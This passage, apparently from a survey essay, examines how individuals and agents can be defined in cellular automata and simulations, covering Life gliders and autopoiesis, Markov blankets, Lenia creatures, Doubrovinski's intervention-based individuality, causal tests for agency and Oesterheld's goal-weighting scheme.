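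The block also suggests that closure may be too easy to achieve. Conor Doherty, asked in a newsletter, The Observer, whether a block is autopoietic, answered that it is closed but has nothing like a metabolism and is "more like a rock". Gaul notes that the original definition includes trivial cases, where none of the processes really depends on the others. In a living cell, by contrast, most reactions would nearly stop without the enzymes that other reactions supply. Unlike a rock, though, the block can repair minor damage. If one of its four ON cells is switched off, that cell has exactly three ON neighbours, so it turns back on at the next step.

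### What a glider can survive

Once we know where a glider's border is, we know which cells to disturb. An undisturbed glider alternates between two basic shapes, a *wedge*, as at step 0 of the glider drawn earlier, and a *rocket*, as at step 1. For each shape, Beer tried all 16,777,216 settings of the ring of 24 cells around the glider, with the rest of the grid empty.

Nearly all the disturbances are fatal. The wedge survives 72,440 of them (0.43%) and the rocket only 22,496 (0.13%). They have 1,148 in common, so 16,683,428 settings of the ring destroy a glider whichever shape it is in. *Surviving* here means that there is still a glider one step later, though it may be doing something else:

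- Of the settings that a wedge survives, 8,320 make no difference to it, 21,112 change its next shape but not its direction of travel, and 43,008 turn it round.
- Of those that a rocket survives, 15,456 make no difference and 7,040 send it off in a mirror-image direction.

One can work out these numbers by hand from the law. For example, 8,192 of the settings turn a wedge into a rocket heading back the way it came. For this to happen, a certain OFF cell must stay OFF even though three of its neighbors in the glider are ON. Exactly three ON neighbors would turn it ON, so a cell outside the glider must also be ON, bringing the total to four. Similar reasoning fixes six more cells of the ring as OFF and allows only four patterns among another six. The other eleven can be in any state, which gives $2^{11} \times 4 = 8{,}192$. The glider's own requirements therefore determine which surroundings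 count as the same for it. Beer finds six such classes in all, and none of them is one that people would pick out by looking at the ring. Biehl's definition of perception generalizes these classes.

A glider that survives one step of a disturbance rarely survives for long. When Beer lets the disturbance develop by the law of Life, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 survivable settings leave a glider after two steps, and 2,241 leave one after more than ten. Those 2,241 are about one in 7,500 of all settings, survivable or not. *Resilient Life* (2020) disturbed many other patterns from the Game of Life and also found that resilience is rare.

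Beer sees the split between survivable and fatal surroundings as a simple version of good and bad for the glider. This would matter for Barandiaran and colleagues' third condition for agency, that a system has a norm of its own. Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of those colleagues, objects that autopoiesis only distinguishes survival from disintegration. For situations to be better or worse for a system, he argues, it must also regulate itself in relation to the limits of what it can survive. Beer replies that a glider's reaction to one disturbance changes which disturbances it can survive next, and that this already amounts to valuing situations differently. This seems to credit the glider with too much. A rocket is much more fragile than a wedge, yet an undisturbed glider turns into a rocket every second step, whatever is coming towards it.

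### When a repaired pattern is the same one

Beer did not define which patterns in general are individuals. Biehl suggests this is because the papers leave undecided what happens when closure breaks briefly and then returns. The block with a missing corner illustrates the options.

If closure must never lapse, the repaired block is a new individual, and a cell that patched a hole in its membrane might be one too. Beer considers requiring only the *potential* for closure, which would let the block keep its identity. But then a long series of disturbances could take a pattern further and further from the organization that was supposed to define it. If instead an individual lasts as long as there is closure of any kind, a blinker could turn into a glider and still be the same individual.

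Gaul faces the same decision with larger blocks, in a family of automata where each cell responds to a wider neighbourhood. Some of these blocks can have two stray ON cells in their border and return to normal one step later. Gaul wants to count the disturbed form as a block too, but someone then has to decide how many steps a recovery may take. Gaul concedes that the set of acceptable forms is therefore "partially observer dependent". Complete local integration avoids this particular decision because it scores a pattern over its whole duration and doesn't require any arrangement to recur.

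In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer uses a practical rule for identifying gliders over time. A glider at one step is the same as a glider at the next if the later one lies entirely within the region that the earlier one could have influenced. Enthusiasts have built devices in Life that turn gliders around, but in every case Beer examined, the device destroys the glider and makes another several steps later. By Beer's rule, the first glider has died, even if someone watching the screen would say it had bounced.

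Borders of this kind can overlap. In one of Beer's runs, a disturbed glider produces a second glider, and at first some of the OFF cells belong to both. The two then move apart and continue indefinitely. Two gliders can affect each other directly only when their borders overlap. If both survive and the grid is otherwise empty, each continues exactly as it would have alone. A rule that assigned every cell to only one individual would have to divide the shared cells without any basis in how the gliders behave.

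### Markov blankets

Beer's method needs a repeating pattern, but warm, noisy matter seldom repeats exactly. A more statistical idea of a boundary is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that makes inside and outside independent once their values are known. The name comes from work on probabilistic networks, where statisticians use blankets to identify which variables they can safely ignore.

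In a simple example, five cells, A to E, sit in a row, and a fair coin decides whether A is ON. Each later cell copies the one on its left with probability 3/4 and otherwise takes the opposite state. A and C then agree 62.5% of the time, so A gives some information about C. But if we already know that B is ON, A and C are each ON with probability 0.75, and both are ON with probability $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. A and C are therefore independent once we know B, so A gives no further information about C. Likewise, E gives no further information about C once we know D. If C is the inside, B and D are its blanket, and A and E are the outside.

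Other parts of the row also have Markov blankets. B has the blanket A and C, while B and C together have the blanket A and D. In this row of five, eleven runs of one or more neighbouring cells have a blanket with something left outside it. The inside need not be in one piece. The definition treats inside and outside alike, so we could equally call the two ends, A and E, the individual and C its environment. Having a Markov blanket is therefore an easy condition to meet, and a theory of individuals needs a criterion for which blankets matter.

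In networks with branches, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why the last group is included, suppose that two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights up if the coins match. The coins are independent, but anyone who can see the lamp can work out one coin's result from the other's. So the first coin's blanket has to include the second coin as well as the lamp.

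The neuroscientist Karl Friston used blankets to pick out a living thing in a simulated soup, in *Life as We Know It* (2013). In Biehl's account there are 128 particles, which affect one another only when they are close. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Record which particles came close to each other during the last 256 seconds, in a table of ones and zeros $A$.
2. Combine the table into $B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A$, which links each particle to its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects.
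3. Score each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster, using the eigenvector of $B$ with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Call the eight highest-scoring particles the inside.
5. Call the particles that influence the inside *sensory*, those that the inside influences *active*, and the rest external.

Friston argues, as part of what he calls the *free energy principle*, that the inside of such a system will appear to infer what is happening outside, and that its active part will appear to preserve the whole. If the argument worked, one mathematical condition would identify an individual and account for its perception, its action and even its goal.

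But which individual the method finds depends heavily on the procedure. Biehl points out that eight is an arbitrary number and that the method finds exactly one individual at every moment, however many there seem to be. The method also doesn't connect one moment with the next. If the links among one group of particles weaken while those among another group strengthen, the inside can suddenly jump from the first group to the second, and the method would treat this as the same individual continuing.

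Later critics challenged both the mathematics and the interpretation. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai show that works in this tradition define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and that key steps of the original argument need previously unstated assumptions. They also give counterexamples to its central result.

Defining a boundary by whether it blocks influence can give a different result from defining it by statistical independence. Suppose a new coin toss sets a middle cell at every step, and the cells on either side copy its previous state. The outer cells do not influence each other, directly or indirectly, so the middle cell blocks influence between them. But they always match, because they copy the same toss. The middle cell's present state comes from a later toss, so knowing it does not make the outer cells statistically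 independent. Two cells can also be independent at any given moment even though one influences the other, as when a cell flips whenever a random cell outside it is ON.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They treat the objections as concerning an early formulation, and discuss which kinds of coupling between the parts are compatible with a blanket and how exact inference differs from approximate inference. Their reply may well rescue the mathematics, but the more conditions a system has to meet, the less one can conclude just from its having a blanket.

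In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after Judea Pearl, is a feature of a model that helps its user draw inferences. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world. Moving from the first to the second requires philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics doesn't supply. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answer this kind of charge in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). In their view, the free energy principle is openly a model of systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings, so using it doesn't mistake the map for the territory. This is a fair defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but it doesn't help someone who needs a blanket to determine how many individuals there are, because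 the row of five cells has too many blankets under any reading.

Blankets made of fixed variables also fit living things poorly, because living things move and exchange matter. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) addresses this problem with an algorithm that tracks small moving elements. It labels each one by its current role, such as the interior or the boundary of an object, while also learning the large-scale rules by which the object behaves. An element's label can change over time. In simple simulations, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls), a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaotic motion) and a simulated cell. The fuse is the interesting case for individuation, because the flame moves along it while the material stays where it is,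 much as a glider moves through fixed cells. This notion of an object covers flames and desk toys as well as cells, so one would need another test to tell which objects are agents.

### Creatures in Lenia

Lenia is a cellular automaton in which a cell can take any value from 0 to 1, so that patterns have soft edges and often look like microscopic animals. To update a cell, one takes a weighted average of the cells around it, and a growth function then raises or lowers the cell's value depending on that average:

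$$A_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(A_t + \Delta t \cdot G(K * A_t)\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the state of the grid, $K$ contains the weights, $K * A_t$ is the resulting average at every cell, $G$ is the growth function, and "clip" keeps values between 0 and 1. For some choices of $K$ and $G$, compact patterns form, which researchers call "creatures", that hold their shape as they glide across the grid.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, disturbed four of them in an unusual way. Instead of placing obstacles on the grid, they hid parts of it. If $B$ is 1 for hidden cells and 0 for the others, the average becomes

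$$U_t = \frac{K * \big(A_t (1-B)\big)}{K * (1-B)}.$$

The division keeps hidden cells from being counted as empty. It leaves them out of the average and gives the visible cells more weight, so if every visible cell nearby has the value 0.4, the average is 0.4 however many are hidden.

They started each creature in the middle of ten layouts of hidden regions, facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for 2,000 steps each time. Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the hidden regions, and the fourth usually died on meeting one. The best performer, the Orbium, started to turn left when a hidden region was ahead on its right, and turned more sharply as it got nearer. Another creature tended to move along the edges of the regions. Cool and colleagues call this behaviour *agnosiophobia*, a fear of the unknown, though nobody designed it and the rule contains no instruction to avoid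 anything.

To find out how it works, they placed a permanent, hidden patch of three by three cells at each point of each creature's body in turn, and recorded how long the creature took to recover, how distorted it became and how far its heading changed. Patches on the right generally turned a creature left, and vice versa. The spots that caused large turns lay next to those that caused death or lasting damage, and every large turn involved a long recovery with severe distortion. They attribute this to dynamics that restore a creature's shape but not its heading, so a creature that comes close to destruction can recover facing another way. In the Orbium, the sensitive spots lie in front of the lethal ones, so it usually turns before the lethal spots reach a patch. In the fourth creature, however, the lethal zone lies along the front edge.

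To measure recovery, Cool and colleagues had to decide when a creature was still the same creature, and they say that where a creature begins and ends is not given in advance. They describe each state by its *profile*, a list of all the non-zero values on the grid from highest to lowest. The distance between two states is the average gap between their profiles. For example, profiles of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 are $(0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.07$ apart. For each kind of creature, they took 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed specimens, computed a typical profile and recorded the greatest distance of any snapshot from it. A disturbed creature has recovered once its distance from the typical profile, averaged over five steps, falls below that limit. It is dead if almost nothing is left on the grid. Anything else counts as not recovered, including patterns that have spread out of control or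 changed into something else.

This is a sensible way to check on a known creature, and Cool and colleagues report that it reliably separates these outcomes. But it doesn't adequately describe what the creature is, because sorting the values discards their positions. Scattering the Orbium's cells across the grid would leave the profile unchanged. The test works because Lenia's rule doesn't produce such scatterings in practice. It also doesn't require finding a border, since there is only one creature on the grid and every non-zero cell counts as its body. Beer's reasoning would extend the creature beyond those cells, because they respond to hidden regions some way off, before any part of the body is covered, and they depend on the emptiness around them just as a glider's ON cells do.

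The Lenia test also treats interruptions differently from Beer's. When one of the creatures meets a hidden region head-on, it sometimes collapses into a pulsating shape and then re-emerges travelling in the opposite direction. Cool and colleagues count this as a recovery because the profile returns to normal, whereas Beer counted the gliders that came out of turning devices as replacements. The two rules differ on whether an individual can survive temporarily losing its usual form, and neither world contains a further fact that would show which rule is right.

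Grids with several creatures would be harder still. In ordinary Lenia, different kinds of creature need different rules, so they can't live in the same world. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by treating the grid's values as matter that moves about without being created or destroyed and carries part of its own rule with it. When matter with different rules arrives in the same cell, one rule takes over, usually the one that came with more matter, so one creature can convert another's matter into its own kind. In discussing how to measure adaptation in such a world, Plantec and colleagues wonder whether it has "even a notion of individual". The profile test couldn't settle this, because it would pool all the creatures on the grid into a single list.

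## Individuals as regions that carry their own disturbances forward

The profile test in Lenia identifies a creature by its contents, and no test based only on contents can distinguish a creature from an exact copy. If two identical gliders cross a Life grid far apart, a very short program can turn the state of either one into the state of the other. Their positions differ, but so do the positions of a person's two hands, so we can't use a difference in position alone to determine whether we have two individuals or two parts of one.

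Switching off a cell in one glider, however, changes that glider's future but not the other's. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) bases its definition of individuals on this difference. Doubrovinski supplied the guiding ideas and directed the revisions, while Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the theorems and wrote the text. The definition also separates the two distant blinkers that Biehl's test joined because of a shared coin toss, since disturbing one blinker doesn't affect the other. It needs no probabilities for the starting states, because it takes one actual history and counts over the ways of disturbing it.

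### Following a disturbance

The definitions apply to deterministic cellular automata. A *region* is a finite set of cells at one time step. Disturbing a region means intervening on its cells and leaving every other cell alone. A region of ten ON/OFF cells has 1,024 possible settings, and each counts as a disturbance.

What matters is how much a later region shows about the disturbance. Let $\delta$ be the new setting, $W$ the later region and $v_\delta$ the state that $W$ ends up in. Let $z$ be the background information: the law, the two times, the location of the disturbed region and the states of all the cells outside it. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$. The disturbed region *transmits* to $W$ at level $k$ if

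$$K(W \mid z) \le k \quad \text{and} \quad K(\delta \mid z, v_\delta) \le k \ \text{ for at least 3/4 of all } \delta.$$

The condition on $W$ means that a short program can locate the later region. Without it, one could collect traces of the disturbance from cells all over the grid and call those cells a descendant. The condition on $\delta$ means that the later state almost determines the disturbance, with at most $k$ bits missing. For example, if the law moves every cell's state one place to the right at each step, a ten-cell region transmits to the ten cells five places to its right after five steps. The states of those cells then determine which of the 1,024 settings the original region had.

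The disturbed region is *separated* from $W$ at level $k$ if, again for at least 3/4 of the disturbances,

$$I(\delta : v_\delta \mid z) \le k.$$

Here $I$ is a version of mutual information defined using program lengths. It is roughly the number of bits that knowing $v_\delta$ saves in describing $\delta$, so separation means that $v_\delta$ contains almost no information about the disturbance.

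Most disturbances of an $n$-bit region take about $n$ bits to describe, and the bits that reach $W$ and the bits that go missing add up to about $n$. A region with more than about $2k$ bits therefore can't both transmit to $W$ and be separated from it. The fraction 3/4 guarantees this because two groups that each contain three quarters of the disturbances share at least half of all disturbances. More than half are nearly incompressible, so at least one of these belongs to both groups. A region can also neither transmit to $W$ nor be separated from it, perhaps when half of the disturbance gets through.

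No program can compute $K$ in general, but Doubrovinski shows that we can find the number of missing bits by counting. If $2^m$ disturbances all lead to the same later state, about $m$ bits are missing. The two conditions on disturbances are therefore closely related to an earlier measure of information flow by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, as Doubrovinski acknowledges. The condition on locating $W$ and the definition of a lineage still require program length.

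A *lineage* is a series of regions, one for each time step, with two properties. First, its content changes slowly, meaning that for any two neighbouring steps, a program of at most $k$ bits can produce the content at either step from the content at the other. Second, each region transmits to all later ones. The content may still change completely over a long enough time.

Slow change alone is far too weak a condition. If a single glider crosses an empty grid, a short program can recompute the whole history, so even an empty window that drifts off on its own changes slowly in this sense. In simple worlds, then, identifying an individual depends almost entirely on the disturbances. A more complicated starting pattern constrains the series better. If the pattern holds 1,000 incompressible bits and $k$ is 20, a slowly changing series that starts there needs about 50 steps before it can reach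 empty space.

Finally, two lineages belong to the same individual at a given step if they occupy the same region then, or if either one at that step transmits to the other at the same step or later. An individual is a whole group of lineages linked in this way, directly or through other lineages. Drawing the groups at successive steps gives a family tree, in which one individual may split into several or several may merge. If separated lineages later rejoin, the tree contains loops.

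Because the definition depends on where disturbances later spread, it can give odd answers about merging. Doubrovinski describes two individuals that meet, exchange contents and become one at the time of contact. But each lineage carries its disturbances forward, so a disturbance in one before the meeting will typically reach the other afterward. By the definition, the two would then already be one individual before they met. Doubrovinski lists constructing an automaton with a provable loop in its family tree as an open problem.

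### Why it takes both information and intervention

Doubrovinski proves that a definition of this kind needs both its ingredients, using two pairs of one-dimensional worlds.

In one pair of worlds, every cell holds two bits. Under the static law, nothing changes. Under the shifting law, each cell keeps its left-hand bit and passes its right-hand bit to the next cell on the right. We start both worlds with the same message in the left-hand bits of two distant blocks of $q$ cells, and with every right-hand bit at 0. Neither world changes, because the shifting law has only zeros to shift. The two histories are identical, so any quantity calculated from the history alone is the same for both.

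Suppose we fill the left block with random bits. Under the static law, the disturbance stays where it is. Under the shifting law, its right-hand bits travel along the row until $q$ of the $2q$ disturbed bits reach the other block. If the bits have time to arrive, then for thresholds between roughly $q$ and $2q$ bits, the static world contains two individuals and the shifting world contains one.

In the other pair of worlds, each cell might hold eight bits. The faithful law moves each cell's content one place to the right. The lossy law does too, but keeps only one bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the eight bits were 1, and sets the other seven to 0. If only the first bit of any cell is 1 at the start, both laws move the pattern along unchanged, so the histories are again identical. The record of which regions affect which is also identical, because under both laws a change to any one bit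 makes a difference to the same later cells. Yet if we disturb ten cells, all 80 bits arrive under the faithful law and only 10 under the lossy one. For thresholds below about 70 bits, the moving pattern is a lineage only under the faithful law. So we have to measure how much of each disturbance survives, as well as whether it makes a difference.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) contains a parallel argument about reproduction in objects made of a tape and a machine. Two rules can produce the same family tree from the same ancestor, so telling them apart requires replacing the ancestor and seeing what the offspring would then have been.

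Doubrovinski points out that these results show the two ingredients are necessary, but not that these definitions are the right way to combine them. The results also don't count against every rival that avoids intervention, because they apply to tests that use a single history, while Biehl's test uses a probability distribution over many. If the starting distribution makes the right-hand bits random, the static and shifting laws produce different distributions, so Biehl's test can tell them apart.

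### One square becomes four

The main worked example is the *parity rule* on a square grid. A cell is ON at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours (not counting diagonals) are ON. Suppose only one cell is ON. One step later, that cell is OFF and its four neighbours are ON. After another step, only the cells two places away in each of the four directions are ON, because each diagonal cell had two ON neighbours and the original cell had four. After four steps, the only ON cells are the four at a distance of four, after eight steps they are the four at a distance of eight, and so on for every power of two.

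A whole picture behaves the same way, because each ON cell has the same effect whatever else is on the grid, and a cell's state depends only on whether the number of effects reaching it is odd or even. So if a parent pattern fills a square of side $q$, four exact copies of it appear at every time step that is a power of two and at least $q$. At most other times the grid looks scrambled.

Doubrovinski follows four squares of side $q$ that leave the parent's position in the four directions at one cell per step. Each square's contents determine the parent exactly, even when they look scrambled, and a disturbance to any square remains fully readable in that square's later positions. From step $q$ onwards, a disturbance to one square can't affect the other three, because effects travel at most one cell per step and the squares are already receding at that speed. By the definitions, there is one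 individual, the parent, at step 0 and four by step $q$.

This result holds for every threshold from one constant up to $q^2$ minus another. The width of that range measures how robust the division is. For a parent of 100 by 100 cells, the range is close to 10,000 bits wide if the constants are small. But the constants depend on the programming language, and Doubrovinski doesn't calculate them. For a parent of four by four cells, which holds 16 bits, there may be no threshold at which the theorem applies.

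The theorem holds for every possible parent, including a square whose cells are all OFF, so an empty patch of grid also divides into four individuals. This follows from judging a region by what would happen if we disturbed it, though it is strange if we expect an individual to stand out from its surroundings.

So far, someone has had to choose which four squares to follow. Doubrovinski also defines a region's descendants without specifying their location or shape. A descendant is a later region to which the original one transmits. It must be close to the smallest size that allows this, and it must be *connected*, meaning that it can't be divided into two parts that are unable to affect each other in one step. The size limit excludes huge regions that happen to contain a descendant. Connectedness excludes what Doubrovinski calls *chimeras*. For example, the outer halves of the eastern and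 western squares together have as many cells as the parent and determine it exactly, but they come from two separated individuals.

Using this definition, Doubrovinski proves that at times that are large enough powers of two, every descendant overlaps exactly one of the four squares, in at least $q^2 - 3k$ cells minus a constant. A lineage of descendants also overlaps the same square at each of these times. However, it might move away from that square in between, and nobody has proved that lineages in different directions stay separate during those intervals. It remains a conjecture that there are exactly four individuals when their locations aren't specified in advance.

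Computer searches show why the times in between are harder. For a four-by-four parent, usually only four square regions of that size determine the parent, but at steps 12 and 20 sixteen do. For a two-by-two parent at step 13, some connected four-cell regions that determine the parent lie as far as ten cells from the nearest of the four moving squares.

### The ship of Theseus

In the ship of Theseus puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, and someone later builds a second ship from the old planks. People disagree about which ship is the original. Doubrovinski treats the two as lineages with a common start. Before the repairs begin, a disturbance to the ship passes into both later ships, through the hull into the repaired one and through the old planks into the reassembled one, so there is one individual. Once planks have been removed, disturbances to them reach only the reassembled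 ship, and disturbances to the hull reach only the repaired one. The ship has then divided in two, and each threshold gives a definite time for the division. Doubrovinski holds that the question of which ship is the original has no answer beyond this family tree.

That answer is attractive, but Doubrovinski offers it as an illustration without modeling the ship formally, and the formal definitions may not support it. If somebody cuts a notch in an original plank, the notch goes into storage with the plank, and the repaired ship shows no trace of it unless the carpenters copy it onto the new plank. Since a lineage must preserve most disturbances almost completely, a ship that the sailors repair with standard planks would eventually stop being a continuation of the original, however little each repair changed. The reassembled ship would then be the only continuation, and the puzzle would have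 an answer after all.

### The missing membrane

Doubrovinski's theory allows any region as a starting point, so it doesn't produce a single list of individuals. Small regions have descendants inside the descendants of larger ones, possibly at somewhat higher thresholds. Doubrovinski considers this nesting appropriate because cells also sit inside organisms, and organisms inside colonies. The paper introduces *autonomy* to mark some regions as more natural units than others. A region's *collar* consists of all the cells around it within a few steps of influence. The region is autonomous if some later region receives its disturbances in full and at most $k$ bits of any disturbance to the collar. Autonomy is thus a version of the Markov blanket that we test by intervening. A preferred individual would stay autonomous for a long time and over a wide range of thresholds.

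Under the parity rule, no region is preferred in this way, because a disturbance has the same effect whatever is already on the grid. A square containing a picture always gets the same result as an adjacent square of empty background. These squares are also autonomous only at isolated moments. For a four-by-four square with a collar one cell wide, a disturbance to the collar sends 12 bits into the eastern moving square after seven steps, none after eight and 12 again after nine.

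A world with preferred individuals would need boundaries, and Doubrovinski explains why two easy ways to build them don't work. If a membrane consists of cells in a special state, a random disturbance to those cells will almost certainly open it. If it consists of special cells that, under the law, can never change or affect anything, the membrane is secure, but one can find what it encloses by checking which cells can affect which, without measuring information. Doubrovinski wants a membrane that consists of ordinary cells and repairs itself after damage, as the membrane of a living cell does. Nobody has yet constructed a rule under which autonomy provably picks out exactly the regions inside such membranes.

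Even then, the membrane might not count as part of the individual. Transmission requires the membrane's later state to show what the damage was, and it doesn't if the membrane always returns to its usual state. The block in Life is a small example: it restores a missing corner in one step, and nothing afterwards shows which corner was missing. Autonomy would therefore tend to pick out the contents of a membrane and leave the membrane in the collar, whereas autopoiesis counts it as part of the living system. Living things survive partly by erasing the effects of disturbances, but under this theory a region is more likely to count as an individual if it preserves them.

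Doubrovinski compares the theory with four other approaches in a table of seven requirements, which include distinguishing copies, allowing parts to be replaced and representing division. The theory meets all seven, with some qualifications. None of the others do, though several entries are question marks. Doubrovinski says that the entries for the other approaches are provisional and that the table is not a ranking. Both warnings matter, because Doubrovinski designed the definitions to meet these requirements. One of the question marks is for whether studies of autopoiesis in Life can distinguish exact copies. Beer's version apparently can, because the processes that make up one glider don't enable those that make up a distant one.

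### Systems that would act differently

An individual in this sense doesn't have to act, since even an empty square qualifies under the parity rule. A related test for agency also relies on intervention, but it changes how the world responds to a system and leaves the system itself alone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

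Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left in order to end up on the right.

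Kenton and colleagues make this precise with a causal model that has two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables record what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable also has a *mechanism* variable, which records how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's policy are both mechanisms. An agent appears in the model as a mechanism that responds to changes in other mechanisms.

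Further experiments identify the agent's goal. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. The mouse would respond to a change in where the cheese usually is even though nothing else in the model depends on the cheese, so the cheese is the goal. If the choice had no effect on the mouse's position, the mouse wouldn't adapt to anything. This last check excludes variables that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to their consequences. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

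Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the device stays on. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns.

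This is a problem for individuating agents, because the smallest system that passes the test may include an engineer who stopped working on it years ago. The test can also merge systems that we would keep apart. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Doubrovinski's definitions avoid this error because they group regions by whether disturbances pass between them, regardless of goals. What counts as a decision or a goal also depends on which variables the modeller includes.

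In a comment on *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), a forum post that introduced the work, Ryan Carey objected that the variables of a physical system don't come divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms, so someone must first decide what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the variables can be divided when the same situation occurs many times, because an ordinary variable describes one round and a mechanism describes the pattern over many rounds. Everitt added that humans would have a different reflex if they had evolved in a different world, so the reflex's agency comes from evolution, much as a thermostat's comes from its designers.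 Everitt suggested reserving "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves, as humans can and ants probably can't.

That reply deals with the reflex, but it makes inherited agency very common, since nearly every feature shaped by natural selection would have been different in a different world. The account then depends mostly on the distinction between proper and inherited agency. Everitt described these ideas as only half developed.

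Later work by members of the same group made the test a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues ask how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take thousands of generations to evolve warmer fur. They treat adaptation as one of several aspects of agency, along with how many options a system has and how separate it is from its environment. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the original criterion as the basis of what it calls "functional agency", a term chosen because the criterion concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

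The most direct successor is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues. They object that the original test leaves "mechanism" undefined, and show that it identifies an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another with the same causal structure, only because the second doesn't label any variables as mechanisms. Their replacement measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal, at any level of competence, than by guessing at random. A mouse that can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always moves towards it scores 1 bit.

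This measure gives the opposite result for the thermostat. Suppose the room is either too cold or too warm, and the goal is a comfortable temperature. A thermostat connected to a heater always takes the better of its two options, so it scores the full 1 bit. A thermostat connected to a cooler always takes the worse option but also scores 1 bit, because the measure gives the same score for reliably achieving a goal and reliably defeating it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases. They also suggest that measuring behaviour in altered worlds, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish the goals a system really has from those that merely happen to predict its behaviour.

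## Counting every structure and weighting it by the goals that explain it

The tests for agency in the last section apply only once somebody has picked a system, and most tests for individuals either leave too many candidates or set a boundary that depends on a further choice. Oesterheld avoids that choice by counting every structure and weighting it by how well various goals would explain it. A brain should therefore get a lot of weight and a random scatter of cells very little.

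### The intentional stance

The weights come from an idea of Dennett's, who distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we work from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, we work from what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it probably wants and believes, and expect it to do whatever would best get it what it wants. Nobody can follow the currents in a chess computer well enough to predict its next move, but a decent player who assumes that it wants to win can often guess the move.

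The stance also works, more or less, for much simpler things. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples from Dennett: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Giving a falling stone the goal of reaching the ground does little to predict its path, because the goal doesn't explain why the path is a parabola, and Newton's laws already predict it. For a thermostat, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, so neither stance has a clear advantage. Their game-playing computer is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of its neural network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network can play well just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead, so the intentional stance can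 be useful for a system that does no planning.

Dennett's observer predicts behaviour from a goal, whereas Oesterheld infers from a structure which goals it probably has.

### From a structure to its goals

Oesterheld's worlds are more general than ordinary cellular automata because the cells needn't form a grid and distant cells may affect each other directly. A *space* is any finite set of cells, connected or not, and a structure $s$ assigns a state to each cell in a space. The world's law $d$ turns each state of the whole world into the next, so a history $h$ satisfies $h(n) = d(h(n-1))$.

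Because a structure exists at only one time step, the scheme counts a glider crossing the grid as a long series of separate structures. Nobody therefore has to decide whether the glider that comes out of a collision is one of those that went in.

Goals are utility functions over whole histories. Oesterheld uses numbers rather than rankings because one can add up the numbers of different individuals. How could anyone find out which goals a structure has? With a very odd organism, Oesterheld suggests, we might put it into different environments and see what it brings about in all of them. That needs two corrections. Entropy (roughly, disorder) increases around every organism, but it would increase without the organism too, so we don't conclude that the organism wants it. And some goals are so complicated or specific that they are implausible from the start. Bayes' theorem takes care of both:

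$$P(u \mid s@i) = \frac{P(s@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s@i)}.$$

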